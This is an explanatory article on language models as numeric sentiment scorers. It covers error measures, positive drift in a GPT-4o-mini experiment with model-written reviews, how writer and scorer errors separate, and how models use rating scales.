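# Language models as sentiment scorers: positive drift, mixed reviews, long texts, and scoring text written by a related model

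## What a sentiment score is and how its errors are measured

Sentiment analysis uses computers to work out how positive or negative a text is. Companies apply it to customer reviews, and researchers apply it to surveys, news articles and social media posts. The result can be a label (positive, negative or neutral), a star rating, or a number between 0 and 1 that gives the degree of positivity (Mohammad, 2020, *Sentiment Analysis*).

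Much of this work now uses language models, programs trained on large amounts of text that can follow a written instruction. The user supplies a text and asks for a number. For example, Weitl-Harms and Hastings (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Usage for Efficient and Explainable Numerical and Classified Implicit Sentiment*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o students' comments on a programming project and asked for one score between 0.00 and 1.00, to two decimal places. The model returned a number such as 0.85, with a few lines of explanation. A language model used this way is a *sentiment scorer*. It produces the digits of "0.85" piece by piece, as it produces any other text, rather than taking them from a built-in gauge of positivity. This affects which numbers it tends to use.

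### From labels to degrees

Early research mostly sorted texts into positive and negative. In *Seeing stars*, Pang and Lee (2005) instead predicted how many stars a critic gave a film from the text of the review, with the rating removed. Errors in predicting stars vary in size, whereas a positive or negative label is either right or wrong. If the critic gave four stars, predicting three is a smaller error than predicting one.

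Pang and Lee first checked that people can judge degrees of sentiment from text. They read pairs of reviews by the same critic and judged which was more favourable. They were right every time when the hidden ratings were at least one and a half stars apart, 83% of the time at one star apart, and 69% at half a star. Guessing would have given 33%.

Graded scoring has since become a standard research problem. *SemEval-2026 Task 3* (Yu, Becker and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition with more than 400 participants, whose systems had to rate opinions from 1 (extremely negative) to 9 (extremely positive), with 5 as neutral.

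Three kinds of tool produce such numbers. The oldest is the word list, and the best known is VADER, which Hutto and Gilbert (2014) built for social media. Ten people rated each candidate word on a scale from −4 to +4, and the final list has about 7,500 entries. "Okay" has the value 0.9, "good" 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5. Five rules then adjust the values for exclamation marks, capitals, intensifiers such as "extremely", negation, and the word "but". The last rule halves the weight of whatever precedes "but" and raises the weight of what follows by half. In "The food here is great, but the service is horrible", the raw values add up to +0.6. The rule changes the sum to 1.55 − 3.75 = −2.2, so the sentence counts as negative. Much of VADER's appeal is that anyone can retrace this arithmetic. *Beyond Stars* (Zuhir, Salim and colleagues, 2025) notes that VADER has trouble with sarcasm,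 phrases like "not bad" and specialist vocabulary, and tends to call too much text neutral.

A trained classifier learns from rated examples instead. If it outputs a number, it is called a regression model in statistics. In *NCL-BU at SemEval-2026 Task 3*, Wu, Rusnachenko and Liang (2026) trained XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual neural network, to minimize the squared difference between its outputs and human ratings. A final step squeezes the output into the range 0 to 1, multiplies it by 8 and adds 1, so that every prediction is between 1 and 9. Such a model learns the patterns in its training data, including unhelpful ones. The English reviews in this set had an average rating of about 6.1, and the model pulled its scores for harsh opinions towards that average. For example, one reviewer advised skipping a café if the line was long and praised the coffee next door. The model predicted 7.38 for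 the café, compared with a human rating of 2.88.

The third tool is the prompted language model, which needs at most a handful of rated examples, given in the prompt. Wu and colleagues compared their trained network with several such models. On English laptop reviews, the network's typical error for positivity and excitement combined was 1.11 points, against 1.62 for Meta's Llama 3 70B and 1.97 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They tried only one style of prompt, and newer models have replaced these, so the size of the gap is dated. They suggest that one reason for the gap is that the network could learn how these raters used the 1-to-9 scale from thousands of examples, while the prompted models had six. That reason is likely to stay relevant for longer than the figures.

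The order can reverse when nobody has rated thousands of similar texts. Weitl-Harms and Hastings found that GPT-4o followed human ratings of comments from 50 students far more closely than VADER or a classifier trained on tweets did.

### Four targets for one text

An error in a score presupposes a *graded target*: the number on a scale that the score should have matched, such as 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 7 out of 10. Studies use four kinds of target, and the choice between them matters more than it might seem. Take an invented hotel review:

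> Decent little place. Clean room, kind staff, though the lift was out of order all week.

The guest who wrote the review is sparing with praise and gave four stars out of five, which is 0.75 on a scale where one star is 0 and five stars are 1. Twenty other people read the text and rate it 0.60 on average. A hotel inspector, whose guidelines treat a broken lift as a serious fault, rates it 0.45. Suppose the same text had instead come from a language model told to write a review at 0.65. A scorer that returns 0.65 is then 0.10 too low compared with the guest's rating, 0.05 too high compared with the readers' average, 0.20 too high compared with the inspector's rating, and exactly right compared with the model's target. The four values differ without anyone having made a mistake, because the guest rated a week's stay, the readers rated two lines of text, the inspector applied a standard, and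 the model's target was set before the text existed.

Such gaps appear in real data. Pang and Lee note that an understated author's high praise can seem lukewarm, and that critics use their scales differently, so 2.5 stars out of four is always a bad review from Roger Ebert but may be a good one from another critic. Zuhir and colleagues, citing earlier work, report that stars and text are inconsistent in about 20% of app reviews. Authors' feelings are even harder to recover. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 123 people to label the emotions in their own social media posts, then had other people and five language models label the same posts. Agreement with the authors ranged from none to fair (0 to 0.45, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The models did better than the human readers on most emotions. The study used emotion labels rather than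 sentiment scores, but the same difficulty applies to scores because authors don't express everything they feel in the text.

Some studies nonetheless use the writer's own rating as the target. *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (2026) used essays by American service workers who rated their own mood as they wrote. *PAIR* (2026), a study of a conversational agent, compared estimates with people's own reports of how positive they felt. Estimates from a word list were off by 1.68 points on average, and those from a prompted model by 1.33.

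The most common target in research is the average rating of other readers. Yu and colleagues averaged ratings from five readers per text, and Hutto and Gilbert from twenty. The average also depends on what the readers are asked. In *EmoBank*, Buechel and Hahn (2022) had separate groups rate the same 10,000 sentences for the writer's emotion and for the emotion the sentence would evoke in an average reader. They give the example "Italy defeats France in the World Cup Final", which may be neutral for the journalist but is far from neutral for readers in either country.

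Experts can also judge text differently from other human raters. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one language model's ratings of 1,600 summaries with ratings of the same summaries by three experts and five crowdworkers. The correlation, a measure explained below, was between 0.43 and 0.61 with the experts and between 0.03 and 0.07 with the crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' average rating was reliable, so they were responding to something else rather than answering at random. The study measured the quality of summaries, not the sentiment of reviews, but it suggests that any claim that a scorer "agrees with humans" should specify which humans.

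The fourth kind of target exists only when a language model, called the *writer model*, produced the text being scored. In *Utilizing Large Language Models to Synthesize Product Desirability Datasets*, Hastings, Weitl-Harms and colleagues (2024) gave a writer model a random number between 0.0 and 1.0 and asked for a product review to match. This method supplies targets across the whole scale with little effort. But no reader assigned the number, and a gap between target and score may come from the writing as easily as from the scoring.

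The writer and the scorer may be the same model or related models. A *model family* is a set of models from one developer that share training data, methods or an ancestor model, as GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini do. Developers publish little about how they train their models, so outsiders usually have to infer from the names whether two models are related. The same model and a related model are worth treating as separate cases. *Play Favorites* (2025) estimates a judge's bias towards its own output separately from its bias towards its family's output.

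### Measuring the error

The *signed error* of a score *s* with target *t* is *s* − *t*, so +0.10 means the scorer was too favourable by a tenth of the scale. The average signed error over many texts shows which way a scorer tends to err, and an average above zero is called *positive drift*. Errors in opposite directions cancel in this average. The *mean absolute error* ignores the signs and gives the average size of an error. Many papers, including those from the SemEval competition, instead report the root mean square error, which gives large errors extra weight.

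Correlation measures something else, namely how closely scores and targets follow a straight line. The usual version, Pearson's *r*, is

r = Σ(s − s̄)(t − t̄) / √[Σ(s − s̄)² × Σ(t − t̄)²]

where s̄ and t̄ are the average score and the average target. It runs from −1 to 1. A related version, Spearman's, applies the same formula to ranks.

In the line *s* = *a* + *b* × *t*, the slope *b* is the rise in the score for each unit of rise in the target, and the intercept *a* is the score on the line when the target is zero. A perfect scorer has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. A slope below 1 together with an intercept above 0 usually indicates *scale compression*, in which the scorer rates very negative texts too high and very positive ones too low.

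Five invented reviews of a loudspeaker show how these measures can give different results. Scorer A scores every review exactly 0.10 too high. Scorer B compresses the scores towards the middle. Scorer C's errors have no consistent direction.

| Review | Target | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Died on day one, no refund." | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| "Works, but it hums constantly." | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
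| "It does the job." | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| "Good sound, easy to set up." | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| "Best speaker I have owned." | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Mean signed error | | +0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Mean absolute error | | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Correlation | | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Slope | | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Intercept | | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

Scorer A has a perfect correlation even though all its scores are wrong. Adding 0.10 to every score also adds 0.10 to the average score, so each difference *s* − s̄ stays the same, and so does *r*. Multiplying every score by a positive constant doesn't change *r* either, because the constant cancels between the numerator and the denominator, so Scorer B also gets 1.00. Scorer C has the lowest correlation, although it has the smallest typical miss and no drift. Scorer A is faultless for ranking the five reviews, but its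 correlation does not show that it is the wrong tool for measuring average customer satisfaction or for forwarding every review below 0.55 to the complaints department.

Medical statisticians have warned for decades that correlation does not measure agreement, mostly when writing about laboratory methods. *Cell Counting in Human Endobronchial Biopsies* reports an extreme case in which two ways of counting cells correlated strongly, but the slope between them was about 0.01 or less, partly because they used different units. Researchers nevertheless report correlations for language models too. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) collects 13 studies that correlate a model's scores with experts' scores. It gives a median correlation of 0.69 and cautions that such figures measure how similarly the scores are ordered, not how closely they agree.

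A milder version of Scorers A and B appears in Weitl-Harms and Hastings's data. The target was the average of three annotators' ratings, with a mean of 0.76 across the 50 students. GPT-4o scored the same comments in two set-ups and reached a correlation of 0.97 in both, but its errors differed. When it gave each student one overall score, its mean was 0.77. When it scored each student's five comments separately and the researchers averaged the results, its mean was 0.72 and its standard deviation was 0.15, against the annotators' 0.19. The slope in this second set-up, which is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations (0.97 × 0.15/0.19), was about 0.77.

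Studies that report several error measures together let readers separate bias from scatter. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compared two small open models with human raters. Llama 3 8B had a mean absolute error of 27.7 points and a mean signed error of +23.0. Mean absolute error can never be smaller than the size of the mean signed error, so most of Llama's error was bias in one direction, which subtracting a constant would largely remove. For Qwen2.5 7B, the figures were 18.6 and +9.5, and about half of the error was scatter that subtracting a constant could not remove.

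Correlation and absolute error can rank two sets of ratings in opposite orders. Buechel and Hahn measured how well individual raters matched the group average. For positivity, ratings of the reader's emotion had a higher correlation than ratings of the writer's emotion (0.74 against 0.70) but a larger absolute error (0.35 against 0.30). The reader ratings lay further from neutral. A wider spread tends to raise correlation and leaves more room for large errors.

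A fitted slope of 0.9 is weak evidence of compression, because chance variation in the human ratings used as targets flattens the line even when the scorer is perfect. The ends of the scale have a similar effect, because a text with a target of 0.95 cannot receive a score more than 0.05 too high. Plotting the signed errors is often the quickest check. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* recommends the Bland–Altman plot, which plots the difference between two raters against their average. In one of its examples, the plot shows overestimates at low values and underestimates at high ones, in data with a rank correlation of 0.94.

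## An experiment in which a model writes reviews to a target score and a model scores them

In October 2024, Hastings and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write 3,000 reviews of imaginary software products and then score them. They needed test data for the Product Desirability Toolkit, a Microsoft survey method in which people pick five words that describe a product and explain each choice. The real datasets they list contain between 10 and 56 respondents, whereas GPT-4o-mini could write 1,000 reviews for about ten cents. They mainly wanted to know whether the model could write to a target score, but the study also shows positive drift and trouble scoring mixed reviews and long ones. The scorer is always either the model that wrote the reviews or a close relative.

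The models are now old. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o-mini, and the larger GPT-4o that served as a second scorer, on 14 January 2027. The error sizes below come from those two models, and newer ones may do better or worse. The design and the arithmetic apply to any model.

### Three ways to write 1,000 reviews

The toolkit has 118 words, such as "Familiar", "Overwhelming" and "Essential". Palmer (2012) notes that its designers made 60% of the words positive and 40% negative or neutral. Hastings and colleagues used the list in three ways, each for 1,000 reviews.

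In *Word+Review*, a program drew a random target between 0 and 1 and ten random words from the list. GPT-4o-mini chose a word to suit the target and wrote a comment explaining the choice. The comments averaged about 49 words and tended to repeat the chosen word. To reduce this repetition, *Review+Word* had the model first write a review to match the random target and then pick a word to match the review. These reviews averaged about 76 words.

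In *Supply-Word*, the program drew one word but no target score. GPT-4o-mini gave the word a score between 0.00 and 1.00, then wrote a review to fit both the word and the score. The team added this method because the other two left some of the 118 words unused. The reviews were about 128 words long on average, and 79% of them began with "I recently".

In Supply-Word, the target is the sentiment score that GPT-4o-mini itself gave a single word, such as 0.75 for "Familiar" or 0.45 for "Inconsistent". Most words on the list are positive and none received 0.00, so the average target was 0.65, compared with about 0.50 for the random targets. The gap between target and score therefore compares the model's rating of one word with its rating of a whole review, and there is no particular reason for the two to match. The review for "Familiar", for example, likens the software to "a breath of fresh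 air", which is more positive than the word itself.

The writing prompts also gave the model a target sentiment score between 0 and 1 without describing how a review at an intermediate score, such as 0.3 or 0.6, should sound. The published wording doesn't specify which end of the scale is positive, although the scoring prompts do.

In Word+Review, the ten words the model could choose from could also conflict with the target score. If a fifth of the toolkit's words are negative, about one in eleven random lists contains no negative word. In one such case, with a target of 0.1, GPT-4o-mini chose "Unhelpful", which was not on the list.

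### Two scoring prompts

The team took its first scoring prompt from an earlier project, *Using LLMs to Establish Implicit User Sentiment of Software Desirability* (Weitl-Harms, Hastings and Lum, 2024). In that project, larger models scored a word chosen by a survey respondent, then adjusted the score based on the respondent's explanation. GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude did this well. GPT-4o-mini usually did too, but in 57 cases it raised the score by 0.50 or more when it should not have.

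One of these reviews had a target of 0.10 and the word "Undesirable". The imaginary customer was disappointed and frustrated, and found many features lacking. GPT-4o-mini gave the word 0.10, which seems right, and then adjusted the score to 0.80. It explained that the new score "reflects a stronger negative sentiment", which fits the review but contradicts the number. Perhaps the model used the second number for the strength of the feeling, so that 0.80 meant "very disappointed". The prompt also required the scores before the explanation, so the model had already produced 0.80 when it began to explain. The study did not test whether either of these caused the mismatch.

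Occasional failures of this kind can shift an average. Among 1,000 reviews, 57 increases of at least 0.50 raise the mean score by at least 0.0285 (57 × 0.50 / 1,000). These failures affect negative reviews most, because those have the most room for an increase.

The prompt's structure can't be the whole cause. In later work on survey answers, Weitl-Harms and Hastings used a similar two-step prompt with GPT-4o-mini. In their sample output, the model lowered one unhappy respondent's score from 0.20 to 0.10 after taking the explanations into account, which is the right direction.

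Hastings and colleagues replaced the two-step prompt with a prompt for a single score covering the word and review together. They report better behaviour with the new prompt and used it for all three sets, so the 57 failures do not affect the results below. They also had GPT-4o rescore the Supply-Word reviews to see how much the choice of scorer mattered.

### High correlations and a positive drift

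The signed errors, slopes and intercepts in this table follow from the published means, variances and correlations.

| | Word+Review | Review+Word | Supply-Word | Supply-Word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
| Mean target | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Mean score | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Mean signed error | +0.07 | +0.03 | +0.09 | +0.09 |
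| Mean absolute error | 0.128 | 0.091 | 0.103 | 0.09 |
| Correlation | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Variance of targets | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Variance of scores | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Slope | 1.12 | 1.15 | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| Intercept | 0.01 | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

All four columns show positive drift. The two Supply-Word columns have the highest correlations and also the largest drift.

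For Word+Review, the correlation and the two variances give this slope:

0.93 × √(0.13 / 0.09) ≈ 1.12

The intercept is 0.58 − 1.12 × 0.51, or about 0.01. On this line, a review with a target of 0.20 scores about 0.23, and one with a target of 0.60 scores about 0.68, so the drift grows from 0.03 to 0.08. The line reaches the maximum score of 1.00 at a target of about 0.88, so the drift can't keep growing and the true relationship must flatten near the top.

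These figures are calculated from variances rounded to two decimals, so the Word+Review slope could be anywhere from 1.06 to 1.18, and the intercept from −0.03 to 0.05. The Review+Word slope could be anywhere from 1.10 to 1.22. Both ranges are above 1, so rounding does not explain the growth in drift. For Supply-Word with GPT-4o-mini as scorer, the range is 0.97 to 1.10, so the slope could be 1.

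A slope above 1 is the opposite of scale compression. The random targets covered the scale evenly, but the scores clustered near the ends, especially the positive one, with few in the middle. Supply-Word had even fewer mid-range scores, whichever model did the scoring. Hastings and colleagues suggest that mixed sentiment may be the hardest kind for GPT-4o-mini to write, or that the model may be inherently more positive. They also mention the mostly positive word list but did not measure its effect.

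The errors are more consistent in Supply-Word than in Word+Review. In Supply-Word with GPT-4o-mini, the average shift of 0.09 is nearly as large as the mean absolute error of 0.10, so very little of the error came from scores below their targets. The standard deviation of the errors can be calculated from the published *t* statistic of 43, which is the average error divided by its standard error. For 1,000 reviews, the standard error is the standard deviation divided by √1,000, so the standard deviation is about 0.09 × 31.6 / 43, or 0.07. The same calculation for Word+Review gives about 0.13, almost twice the average shift of 0.07. Subtracting a constant would therefore remove most of the error in Supply-Word but would help much less in Word+Review.

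### The mixed review and the long ones

In Word+Review, an unusual number of scores missed their targets by about 0.25. Hastings and colleagues looked at these reviews and found that GPT-4o-mini had often scored mixed ones higher than the text seemed to justify.

Their example uses the word "Flexible" and a target score of 0.60. The imaginary customer likes how easily the software adapts to a personal workflow, says in one sentence that the options "can feel overwhelming until you become accustomed to them", and ends on a positive note. GPT-4o-mini scored the review 0.85. The error of +0.25 is about three times what the fitted line predicts for that target.

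There is less evidence about long reviews. Two Supply-Word reviews missed their targets by 0.45 when GPT-4o-mini scored them. The team writes that in the rare cases of large gaps, GPT-4o-mini appeared to have trouble with long text and GPT-4o did not, but they did not break the errors down by length. Supply-Word had the longest reviews and also the highest correlations, so any harm from length was confined to a few reviews. Supply-Word reviews still averaged only 128 words, which is short compared with many real documents.

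GPT-4o fixed those cases but produced medium-sized gaps elsewhere in the set. The authors attribute these to slight differences in how the two models score sentiment. GPT-4o-mini chose the targets and wrote the reviews, so GPT-4o in effect had to match GPT-4o-mini's standard for a score such as 0.75.

### Writer error and scorer error

Suppose that a panel of people had also read each review and rated it on the same scale. The signed error then splits into two parts:

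score − target = (score − human reading) + (human reading − target)

The first part is the *scorer error* and the second is the *writer error*. If people rated the "Flexible" review 0.80, the writer error would be +0.20 and the scorer error +0.05. If they rated it 0.65, the writer error would be +0.05 and the scorer error +0.20. Hastings and colleagues had no human ratings of the reviews, so they could observe only the sum of the two errors, which is +0.25 for this review. The errors can also have opposite signs, so a small sum may come from two large errors.

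The authors recognised that either the writing or the scoring could be at fault. They attribute the result for the "Flexible" review to the scoring, but suspect that the writing caused the overall tilt towards positive scores, because GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini gave such similar results on the Supply-Word reviews.

Both scorers read the same reviews with the same targets, so the writer error in the formula is the same for both and cancels when one scorer's average is subtracted from the other's. Both averaged 0.74, so the second argument shows only that their average scorer errors are about equal. Those errors could both be zero or both be +0.09, and two models from one family could plausibly share a bias.

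Comparing the two methods with random targets gives the writing explanation some independent support. GPT-4o-mini scored both sets with the same prompt, yet the drift was 0.07 for Word+Review and 0.03 for Review+Word. A scorer that added the same amount to every text would have produced equal drift. The methods differed in the order of writing, and choosing a word from a mostly positive list first may have made the comments more favourable. But the reviews also differed in length and style, and the scorer may have reacted to that.

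The published examples suggest the same thing. One Word+Review comment, written for a target of 0.6, has the words "High quality". The customer praises the software's good results, well-designed features, polished feel and strong value, and has no complaints. Few readers would place that just above the midpoint. A scorer that returned 0.85 would arguably be right, and most of the error would come from the model that wrote the review. The "Flexible" review had the same target but does contain a complaint, so GPT-4o-mini seems to have written to the 0.60 target inconsistently.

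*Scalable and Ethical Insider Threat Detection through Data Synthesis and Analysis* (Gelman and Hastings, 2025) used the same design with a different writer model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 385 employer reviews, 35 at each of eleven target scores from 0.0 to 1.0. Claude's scores for its own reviews had a mean absolute error of 0.089. GPT-4o, which is from a different developer, scored the same reviews with an error of 0.090, and neither model missed a target by more than 0.25. So the scorer did not need to be related to the writer to recover the targets. The paper does not report signed errors, which would show whether these scores also drifted upwards.

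Gelman and Hastings then compared the two models with a human expert on 385 real reviews from the job site Glassdoor. The mean absolute error rose to about 0.25 for both models, almost three times the error on model-written reviews. This doesn't establish that models score model-written text more accurately than human text, because the targets were of different kinds. The expert looked for signs that an employee might harm the company, and reserved 0.8 to 1.0 for neutral or positive attitudes. The models' instructions mentioned insider threats but did not include the expert's levels. A neutral review could therefore get 0.8 from the expert and 0.5 from a model without either having misread it.

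### Survey answers written by people

If GPT-4o-mini scored every kind of text too favourably, the drift should also appear when people are the writers. Weitl-Harms and Hastings tested this with two surveys that used the same toolkit. One is the survey of 50 programming students described earlier, and the other has 56 respondents who tried CARMA, a program that advises ranchers on grasshopper infestations. The target was again the average of three annotators, who included the authors and worked independently. The table shows the mean scores when each model gave one overall score per person.

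| | Programming students | CARMA users |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.77 | 0.68 |

GPT-4o-mini shows no positive drift here, and its scores for CARMA were slightly too harsh. (Another table in the paper gives its mean for the students as 0.74.) The two models' correlations with the annotators ranged from 0.93 to 0.97 across both surveys and both ways of combining the answers. For the students, the annotators' correlations with one another were 0.92 to 0.96, so the models agreed with the annotators' average about as well as the annotators agreed with one another.

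The paper calls a result "statistically significant" when a test finds no difference between a model's mean and the annotators' mean, which reverses the usual meaning. Such a test can miss a real difference if the survey is small, but the student survey was large enough to detect a drift like the one in the synthetic reviews. Its published standard deviations and correlation imply a standard error of about 0.012 for GPT-4o-mini's average error, so a drift of 0.07 would have been more than five times the standard error.

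The Word+Review line predicts a drift of about 0.10 at a target of 0.76, the students' average. The human answers show no such drift, so general leniency in GPT-4o-mini is an unlikely cause. The writer model may instead have produced reviews that were more positive than their targets, or the scorer may be lenient towards model-written reviews in particular. The human answers don't show which explanation is right, and they differ from the synthetic reviews in other ways. They consist of five words with short explanations, though 15 of the 50 students left out the explanations, and they were scored with a different prompt. Only three students had an average annotator score below 0.35, so the survey is a weak test of how the models score negative text.

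The origin of the steep slope is less clear. When GPT-4o-mini gave one overall score per person, its slope against the annotators was about 1.13 for the students and 1.17 for the CARMA users, close to its slopes on the synthetic reviews with random targets. GPT-4o's slopes were 1.02 and 0.98. These figures suggest that GPT-4o-mini itself tends to spread scores towards the ends of the scale. But when separate scores for a student's five answers were averaged, its slope fell to about 0.74, close to GPT-4o's 0.77. The same model can therefore stretch or compress the scale, depending on how much text it scores at once and how its scores are combined.

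Human ratings of the synthetic reviews would separate the writer error from the scorer error. Hastings, Weitl-Harms and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Product Desirability Datasets for Sentiment Analysis Testing*, released all 3,000 reviews under a licence that permits reuse. The writer error depends only on the reviews, their target scores and how people rate them, so researchers can still measure it after OpenAI has shut both models down.

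## How language models use a numeric scale

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words, parts of words, single digits or short strings of digits. Before it writes each token, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If the prompt asks for a rating from 1 to 5, nearly all the probability usually falls on the tokens "1" to "5". The software running the model then either takes the most likely token or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. The user normally sees only the chosen token.

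Here are invented probabilities for two restaurant reviews:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Most likely | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Good food, but we waited an hour." | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 4 | 3.61 |
| "Good food and quick service." | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 4 | 4.23 |

Taking the most likely token gives both reviews a 4. A random draw gives the first review a 4 in 45% of runs and a 3 or lower in 40%, so the same text can get different scores on different runs. The probability-weighted average multiplies each number by its probability and adds up the results:

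1 × 0.02 + 2 × 0.10 + 3 × 0.28 + 4 × 0.45 + 5 × 0.15 = 3.61

This average uses all five probabilities, and the second review scores 0.62 points higher on it. If some probability falls on tokens outside the scale, such as the first word of an explanation, the user divides the sum by the total probability of the five numbers.

*Judging It, Washing It* (2025), which scored companies' climate disclosures, describes a single random draw as noisy and found that weighted averages separated the best-rated companies from the others more clearly. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, ran a larger test on pairs of chatbot answers that people had already compared. The weighted average matched people's choice more often than the most likely token did in 92 of 120 comparisons across models, prompts and datasets. When GPT-4o scored each answer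 separately from 1 to 9, using the weighted average raised accuracy on one dataset from 84% to 88%.

Nearly all of that gain came from ties. GPT-4o's most likely score was the same for both answers in 17% of the pairs, and a tie counted as half right. The weighted average was right in 72% of those pairs, which added about 3.7 percentage points (0.17 × (72 − 50)). *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) also found that using the whole distribution usually beat taking one token, although the best range of scores varied with the model and the dataset.

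Longer numbers complicate the calculation because 85 may be split into two tokens, "8" and "5". *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a scoring model whose first token was almost always a single digit. Averaging over that first token would have turned a score of 85 into 8 without raising an error. Scores such as 0.85 have the same problem because the first token is usually "0" whatever the sentiment.

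Written reasoning also reduces the benefit of averaging. Wang and colleagues found that when GPT-4o explained its reasoning before giving a score, the standard deviation of its probability distribution over scores fell from 10% to 4% of the scale's length. The explanation had largely determined the score, so the weighted average was close to the most likely score.

### Heaping

*Heaping* means that scores cluster on a few numbers. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to rate the negativity of political adverts from 1 to 9, and it gave most of them a 1 or an 8. On scales from 0 to 100, models tend to choose multiples of 5 or 10. The training text may be partly responsible. In one large public collection of such text, "25 percent" appears about 5 million times, compared with about 1 million for "24 percent"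 or "26 percent".

Heaping differs from scale compression, the pull towards the middle described earlier. A scorer that uses only 1, 5 and 9 heaps its scores but doesn't necessarily compress them. One that spreads its scores evenly between 3 and 7 compresses them without favouring particular numbers. Heaping does more harm when the favoured numbers are further apart. Rounding to the nearest 5 on a scale of 100 adds an error of at most 2.5 points, which rarely matters for an average. The rounding can matter for a cut-off, because moving the threshold from 80 to 81 reclassifies every text that scored exactly 80.

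A finer scale does not always spread the scores out. When Wang and colleagues replaced the 9-point scale with a 99-point one, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied in 20% of pairs, up from 17%. For the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, ties fell from 35% to 24%.

In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) varied the range of permitted scores while keeping the texts, instructions and scoring model the same. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini marked answers to maths, coding and writing prompts. On a scale from 0 to 5, it gave the maximum in 79% of cases. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, its most common score was 7.0, given in 58.5% of cases. A score of 7.0 converts to 80 on a scale from 0 to 100, so many answers lost a fifth of their marks because the model used a round number instead of the maximum.

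The choice of scale matters even between ordinary ranges. When the scale changed from 0–5 to 0–1, between 5% and 28% of GPT-5-mini's scores moved by more than 10 points out of 100, depending on the dataset. Stronger models' scores generally changed less. When Kim and colleagues compared the 0–5 scale with one from 0.74 to 1.48, 5% of the scores from Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus moved by more than 10 points, compared with 99% of those from Llama 3.1 8B.

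### Direct scores, comparisons and fine-tuning

Licht and colleagues compared four ways of getting scores from language models, using three collections of political text. The models rated 334 survey answers for fear of immigration, 935 campaign adverts for negativity, and 3,499 statements from congressional hearings for grandstanding. Only negativity is close to ordinary sentiment, but all three qualities are matters of degree.

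The simplest method is to ask the model for a number from 1 to 9 and take the most likely token. A second method is to average the nine numbers, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each.

The third, *pairwise scoring*, shows the model two texts and asks which has more of the quality. A statistical model named after Bradley and Terry then converts many such choices into one score per text. If texts *i* and *j* have scores *zᵢ* and *zⱼ*, the probability that *i* wins is

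P(*i* beats *j*) = e^(*zᵢ*) / (e^(*zᵢ*) + e^(*zⱼ*))

When two texts have equal scores, each wins half the time. When the scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring text wins 73% of the time, and when they differ by 2, it wins 88%. Adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so pairwise scores can rank reviews but cannot, on their own, show whether a review is positive or whether a scorer is too favourable overall. Comparing every pair of 1,000 texts would take 499,500 comparisons, but a sample of the pairs is usually enough.

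The fourth method is *fine-tuning*, or training an existing model further on labelled examples. Licht and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, on pairs of texts that people had compared. It learned to give a higher number to the text people had chosen, and could then score new texts one at a time.

The targets are people's pairwise choices, converted to scores with the same Bradley–Terry formula. Each cell in this table gives the rank correlation with those targets, followed by the root mean square error on a scale from 0 to 1. The prompted model, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, received five examples.

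| | Fear of immigration | Negativity of adverts | Grandstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, pairwise | 0.84 / 0.16 | 0.87 / 0.19 | 0.56 / 0.19 |
| Qwen, weighted average | 0.87 / 0.20 | 0.92 / 0.17 | 0.66 / 0.29 |
| DeBERTa, 2,000 pairs | 0.89 / 0.19 | 0.89 / 0.19 | 0.73 / 0.22 |
| DeBERTa, all training pairs | 0.91 / 0.18 | 0.91 / 0.19 | 0.78 / 0.16 |

Licht and colleagues conclude that pairwise scoring beats plain direct scoring and that the weighted average beats both. The table supports the second claim for ranking, but pairwise scoring had smaller errors on two of the three collections. The choice therefore depends on whether a project needs to rank texts or measure how far apart they are. Fine-tuning helped most on grandstanding, where even 500 labelled pairs gave a slightly better ranking than the best prompted model. Fine-tuning on numerical scores took more data to work well than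 fine-tuning on pairs.

Weighted averaging helps little when a model puts almost all its probability on one token. Llama 3.3 70B ranked the adverts nearly as well as Qwen (0.90 against 0.92), but its root mean square error was 0.25 against 0.17. Even after averaging, its scores bunched around 0.0, 0.9 and 1.0. Developers of commercial models also often restrict access to the probabilities. OpenAI's interface returned only the 20 most likely tokens for GPT-4o, and for more than 90% of texts at least one of the nine scores was missing. The missing scores should usually have little effect on the average, since a token outside the top 20 cannot have a probability above about 5%.

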